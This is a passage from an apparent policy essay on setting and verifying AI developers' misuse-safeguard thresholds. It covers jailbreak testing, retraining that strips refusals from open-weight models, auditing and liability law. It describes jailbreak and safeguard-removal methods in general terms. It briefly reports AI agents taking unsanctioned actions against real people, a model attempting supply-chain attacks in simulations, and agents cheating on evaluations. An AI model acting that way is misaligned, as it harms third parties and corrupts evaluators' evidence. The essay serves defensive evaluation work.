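The developer should also list the events after which it will set the level again. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the model's design, its tools or the way the developer releases it. The list should also cover changes outside the company that make attackers more capable, even if the model stays the same. For example, a new AI agent might find in an afternoon the jailbreaks that used to take a professional 300 hours.

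A review can also lower the level. Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking ability of leading closed models within months. Once they catch up, a hosted model adds less to what criminals can do, but its safeguards still hinder honest programmers. The developer could then reasonably relax some of those safeguards, provided it publishes the new level.

### When the developer publishes the weights

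This procedure gives a much higher estimate of harm for open-weight models. A developer that can repair its safeguards mostly has to consider this year's attackers, but one that publishes weights it can't recall has to count every attacker who will use them while they remain useful. If they remain useful for three years and the harm stays at $24.1 million a year, the total is $72.3 million. The real total may be lower, because attackers will move on to newer models, or higher, because amateurs will have better tools by the third year.

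The safeguards are also much weaker. A safeguards update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described research in which retraining on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. Some newer techniques withstand thousands of steps of retraining. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), that much retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

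Retraining a model still takes more skill than typing a prompt like "recon this", but only one person has to do it. Tse and colleagues divide the users of open-weight models into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download and run. This is the same problem as a published jailbreak, except that the developer can't repair the copies.

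So the useful question about an open-weight model is how much harm people could do with it once its refusals are gone. It makes little sense to ask which attackers those refusals can withstand. Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

OpenAI tried to answer that question before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained version was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

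This test was demanding in one respect, because few attackers know as much about training models as OpenAI does. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because people could use o3 only on OpenAI's servers, behind its safeguards. A slightly weaker model that anyone can alter in private may still add a good deal to what an attacker can do. The comparison with other open-weight models better reflects what an attacker would gain.

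Such tests seem to be rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model known to have been tested this way before release. A developer that skips the test will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen what a retrained copy would do.

If the altered model is too dangerous, the developer can publish a weaker version or remove hazardous material from the training data. Removing the material seems to last better than teaching a finished model to refuse, but the model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies. It would also be hard to remove knowledge of hacking without harming the model's ability to program.

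Or the developer can release the model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives outsiders time to find attacks while the developer can still respond to them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a similar approach, with testable safety criteria for each release. If a model can't meet them, the developer should not publish it.

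The calculation should also include the legitimate uses lost when a developer withholds the weights. Hospitals can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and researchers can study how it works. Security teams can adapt it to defend their own networks. Ramakrishnan suggests that once many models can attack networks, publishing another may help defenders more than it helps criminals.

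A release can also weaken other companies' safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. The closed model's developer would then have to review its own threshold, while the company that published the weights would bear none of that burden.

### Does a published level make developers lazy or help attackers?

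Companies may treat a required level as all they have to do, and Weil makes the same argument against detailed regulation in general.

The risk is real, but it depends largely on what legal protection a developer gets for meeting the level. Suppose the invented developer has met its level for ordinary break-ins, and another measure costing $1 million would stop half of the $6.25 million in yearly harm from state teams. The measure would prevent about $3.1 million of harm a year, so negligence law would still give the developer a reason to add it.

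Legislators may remove that pressure. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois proposal, SB 3444, which would protect developers from some suits over very large harms if they published safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met these conditions would be protected even if it had been careless, so a required level combined with that kind of immunity would become a ceiling.

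Criminals could also use the published level to learn which model is easiest to attack and roughly how much effort an attack would take. But a professional can learn much of this by trying several models for an afternoon, and an amateur will usually follow instructions from a forum. Nobody can learn how to break a model from the number of hours it withstood.

The details of the tests are more sensitive, because a list of the methods that nearly worked would save an attacker weeks. The developer could publicly describe the testers and their hours, access and budget, and show the methods only to a regulator or an auditor. It could also delay publishing a poor result until it had repaired the weakness. For an open-weight model, it would need to make the repair before releasing the weights.

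## How could an outsider check that a model meets the threshold?

Suppose a developer announces that its model meets the invented level for ordinary break-ins, which assumes two professional hackers with 300 hours and $5,000 of computing. An outsider who doubts this has to get similar people to attack the model. If they fail, the outsider then has to work out whether the safeguards are strong or the test was too easy to pass.

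An outsider can't start checking until the developer has put in writing how skilled an attacker its safeguards must stop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) sets out five steps. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, preferably naming the attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether all this is enough. The institute recommends that outside parties collect some of the evidence or review it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises companies to specify attackers' tools, skills and resources. Neither recommends a particular skill level, so a developer could follow the guidance and still test only against amateurs.

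### Testers who match the attacker

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the institute, describe such a test in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer that wants to stop novices with less than $30,000 from causing large-scale harm. It hires contractors who are good at getting past safeguards and also offers a public bounty. The contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for success, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest, partly so that nobody gets bored and stops trying. None of the contractors owns shares in the company, because shareholders gain if the model passes.

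These testers are better at jailbreaking than the novices they stand in for, so if they struggle, novices should struggle more. This method works well for a low threshold. But no testers are better than the best specialists, so for a high threshold an outsider has to hire those specialists or give weaker testers an advantage, such as telling them which safeguard blocked each request.

Testers need subject skill too. A brilliant jailbreaker who can't hack may not notice that the attack code the model wrote doesn't work.

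They also need at least the access an attacker would have. Clymer and colleagues include in that access the internet, other AI models, money to buy jailbreaks on black markets, and anything the developer plans to publish about its safeguards. The man in the OALABS logs used agents from two companies, so a test that allowed only one model would give testers less access than he had.

### What counts as a success

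The checker should define success before testing starts. Clymer and colleagues would grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model gives without safeguards. Testers can submit answers as often as every five minutes and see the score each time. A real attacker gets no scores and may discover a wrong answer only when the attack fails. Deducting points for wrong answers would be more realistic, but only if the testers don't already know the right ones. For a hacking agent, the checker can instead see whether it broke into a practice network.

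The result is a curve that relates the hours each tester spent to the number of requests the model fulfilled. The curve is more useful than a pass-or-fail result because one answer after 250 hours is much less worrying than 40 answers after ten hours.

Clymer and colleagues then use the curve to estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the attack would take 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker's chance of success after 50 days is the same as it would have been after 20 days without them. If most such attackers give up within a month, the safeguards prevent most of the harm, though they don't stop a persistent attacker. The estimate depends on how long attackers persist, which experts have to guess.

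The checker also needs a record of every attempt, including failed ones. If a weak model has a 50% chance of passing any one test, a developer that runs five tests has a 97% chance of at least one pass it can publish. Records also help when AI agents do the testing, because UK AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability.

### Bans, monitoring and repairs

A test of refusals alone can make a hosted model look less secure than it is, because real attackers also lose their accounts. But if the developer bans its testers, they will spend their paid hours opening new accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore test refusals and bans separately. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the checker adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new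 account past the identity checks. Testers can't lawfully buy stolen identities, so experts must estimate how much time buying them would save.

Suppose a team found a jailbreak in 250 hours but would have lost ten accounts along the way, and each new account takes six hours to obtain. The jailbreak then takes 310 hours, just above the 300-hour threshold. If criminals could buy verified accounts in an hour each, it would take 260 hours and the model would fail.

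Under the invented level, the developer also had a week to block a published jailbreak. The checker can test this by reporting a working jailbreak and timing how long the developer takes to block it. Attackers will alter a blocked method, so Clymer and colleagues would have several testers try slightly different versions.

In one of the paper's simulations, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit. The developer allows itself one month to respond, so it has time. But the simulation assumes that attackers need weeks or months of help before they can do large-scale harm, and the paper acknowledges that the approach may fail for faster harms. An agent could break into a company in an afternoon, and for that kind of harm even a one-week response may be too slow.

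For an open-weight model, the checker's main job is to have skilled people retrain it before release and measure what the retrained model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### What it means when every team fails

If *n* independent teams each have the same chance *p* of getting past the safeguards, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A cautious checker can take the highest *p* for which this chance is at least 5%. This value, called the 95% upper bound, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 26% for ten teams.

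| Independent teams, all of which fail | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 60 | 5% | 500 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 20 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a developer that has watched 60 teams fail can't rule out 500 successes among 10,000 real attempts. If one of the 60 succeeds, the bound rises to about 8%.

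In the example for Hand's formula, a safeguard cut the amateurs' success rate to 0.2%. To confirm that, about 1,500 amateurs would have to try and all fail. At $200 each for a day's work, they would cost $300,000, a tenth of the price of the safeguard, which seems affordable. Testing against expert teams would be harder. Sixty teams of five specialists, each working for six months, would need 150 person-years of work, and there may not be 300 such people for hire.

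The formula also assumes that the teams are independent. Ten teams that trained at the same company and try the same list of tricks may provide little more evidence than one team, for which the bound is 95%. The formula doesn't correct for weak testers either. It bounds the success rate of teams like the ones in the test, so 60 failures by students are very weak evidence of how professionals would do. A checker with a limited budget would learn more from a few excellent teams with different backgrounds and plenty of time than from many mediocre ones.

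Real attackers aren't independent either, because they share methods. Clymer and colleagues treat each attempt as independent, though they concede that some of their model's assumptions are false. Suppose 200 skilled criminals a year each have a 1% chance of finding a jailbreak. There is an 87% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and if that person publishes the jailbreak, thousands of amateurs can use it. So when attackers can share a method, a developer's ability to fix jailbreaks quickly is more reassuring than a low success rate among testers.

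Proving that a model fails is much easier. Testers only have to find one jailbreak within the level's limits, and they don't need statistics.

### How long the British institute's experts took

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Its experts defeated one model's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. They needed a new attack and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to defeat those of a model released six months later. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

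The times vary with the type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, one of the institute's researchers, gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. A checker therefore can't use a good result in biology as evidence about hacking. It also can't assume that a more capable model is safer, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

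The results for hacking in 2026 are less encouraging. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, did not clearly do better. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised the model's system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones it was told about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

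Six hours clearly fails the invented level of 300 hours, provided the experts had no more help than an ordinary user gets. But each published time comes from a few attempts by one unusually skilled group, so it doesn't show how many of the criminals who try would succeed.

### Tests that go out of date

After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem then kept the institute from verifying the final version. The published test therefore describes the earlier safeguards, and the public doesn't know whether the update improved them.

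A test result can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This made earlier results less reassuring if they relied on how many hours a human expert needed to find a jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues would keep testing a model for as long as it is in use, for example through a permanent bounty. They would also give testers months to search for jailbreaks, since users will have months. This is sensible for large developers, but repeating a full human test after every small change would be expensive. It would be cheaper to rerun all the old jailbreaks after each update, which a computer can do overnight, and bring back the human testers after a major change or a fixed period. The auditor's certificate should name the version it covers and carry an expiry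 date.

### Who could do the checking?

Auditors are the outsiders most likely to check models in the United States. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have made a voluntary agreement with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they know what to check.

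Companies that hire their own auditors can choose lenient ones, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Ramakrishnan sees a similar problem among the independent organisations that test models today. Former employees of the large AI companies founded many of these organisations and may still own shares in those companies, and all of the organisations need the companies' permission to test. One remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditor and set the fee the developer pays, so that the auditor could fail a model without losing the client.

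State institutes don't need the developer's money, but they may need its consent to test a model before release. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the British institute, the first time it had bypassed the testers there (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would give the institute its new models. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the testers switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks because they wanted to see what the model would attempt by itself. The test therefore does not show how well the complete system resists criminals.

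Companies can reasonably worry that a tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or lose control of a dangerous model. In 2026, during one of UK AISI's own hacking tests, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, examines how private testers could get secure access to closed models. According to a summary by Smart Thinking, it recommends common definitions of each level of access, shared security controls and time limits. These measures would make it harder for developers to refuse access on security grounds, but wouldn't require them to grant it.

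Courts can order a developer to hand over its records, which a voluntary tester can't do. But courts act only after someone has been hurt and has sued. By then the developer may have changed its safeguards many times, so a fair retest would require a copy of the whole system as it was on the day of the attack. The victim would also need an expert witness, and Ramakrishnan expects some victims to have trouble finding one who understands the technology and has no ties to the industry.

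### Presuming that the developer could foresee the harm

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove what the developer should have foreseen, although the developer has most of the evidence. *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 draft by Rane, proposes shifting this burden to the developer. Courts would presume that AI systems behave less predictably than people do, so a developer couldn't excuse its system's harmful action by calling it a surprise. The developer could rebut the presumption with published studies of how its system behaves, tests by independent parties, data and code that others can verify, and a review before anyone uses the system for a new purpose. Taking all these steps would better protect the developer in court, where it would be "fully exposed" if it took none of them.

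Rane's main examples are a self-driving car that hits a jaywalker and a biased hiring tool, not criminals who misuse a sound product. In the imaginary hospital case, the presumption would be that the developer could foresee the red-team story working, unless the developer produced an independent test in which amateurs had tried such stories and failed. The patient's family would no longer have to find out what the company's engineers knew.

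That would help victims and give developers a reason to pay for tests. But the tests Rane describes would need to change, because they use a representative sample of the ways people use a system, and an attacker looks for the unusual request that works. The testers would have to be representative of attackers, and a court can't judge whether they are unless somebody has written down which attackers the testers should represent.

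Independent testing is also better evidence that a developer took care than of what the developer could foresee. If 60 amateurs fail, the developer can still foresee that one of the next 10,000 will succeed. Courts would do better to presume that the safeguards were inadequate against attackers at the stated level until an independent test showed otherwise.

Rane also wants the test data hidden from the developer, as it is from competitors in machine-learning contests, because a developer that has seen the data can train its system to pass. Jailbreaks are harder to keep hidden, because an auditor that finds one has to report it so that the developer can protect the public. The auditor then needs new jailbreaks for the next test.

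### Why a company might prefer not to look

As Ramakrishnan warned, the threat of lawsuits can make companies less willing to investigate. A test that reveals a weakness may help a future victim prove causation and show that the company knew of the danger, and it can expose the company to punitive damages on top of compensation. A company can avoid creating this evidence by not running the test. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test anyway.

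Negligence law gives developers a reason to run a test when it is as cheap and obvious as RAND's $20 hacking retest. The incentive to avoid testing is probably strongest for unfamiliar dangers, where a jury might never learn that a useful test existed. Strict liability wouldn't remove that incentive, because evidence that a company knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Catastrophic Liability*. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can reduce a company's liability and help it get insurance. That is plausible for a company whose records show that it found and fixed problems. But the finding offers little reassurance to a company that expects to find a problem it can't fix, such as a jailbreak that keeps returning in new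 forms.

A safe harbour could encourage testing by protecting a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. Rane would allow safe harbours for developers that are unusually open about dangers, but only in extraordinary or low-risk cases. Kierans and colleagues point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents, and suggest that a similar cap could persuade AI companies to accept certification. But they acknowledge that a cap limits only the compensation, not the possible damage. Victims of a catastrophe would bear any losses above the cap.

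A narrower safe harbour would do less harm. The law could bar punitive damages based on a weakness that the developer found itself, reported to a regulator and repaired within a set time. Victims would still receive compensation, and a developer that ignored a weakness it had found would get no protection. Looking for weaknesses would then reduce a company's legal risk, at least if it could repair what it found.

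Ramakrishnan suggests penalties for developers that don't investigate their models' risks. If a developer negligently injured someone and had not employed competent, independent investigators, it would owe extra damages. After a catastrophe, its directors might have to pay personally. Developers would then gain less from staying ignorant, and directors would still have something to lose if the company went bankrupt. But these penalties apply only after a successful lawsuit, and victims of skilled attackers would seldom win one because they can rarely prove causation.

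For that reason among others, Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate, and must give independent parties the power to check that they do. A state institute could then check a model without the developer's invitation. If every developer has to run the same tests, none gains by staying ignorant or loses customers to a rival that skipped them.

Mandatory testing can still turn into a formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" alongside formal compliance. An AI developer could likewise pass a required test every year while its engineers knew of an attack the test left out. A regulator can make this harder by letting testers choose their own attacks and requiring the developer to disclose every known jailbreak before testing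 begins.
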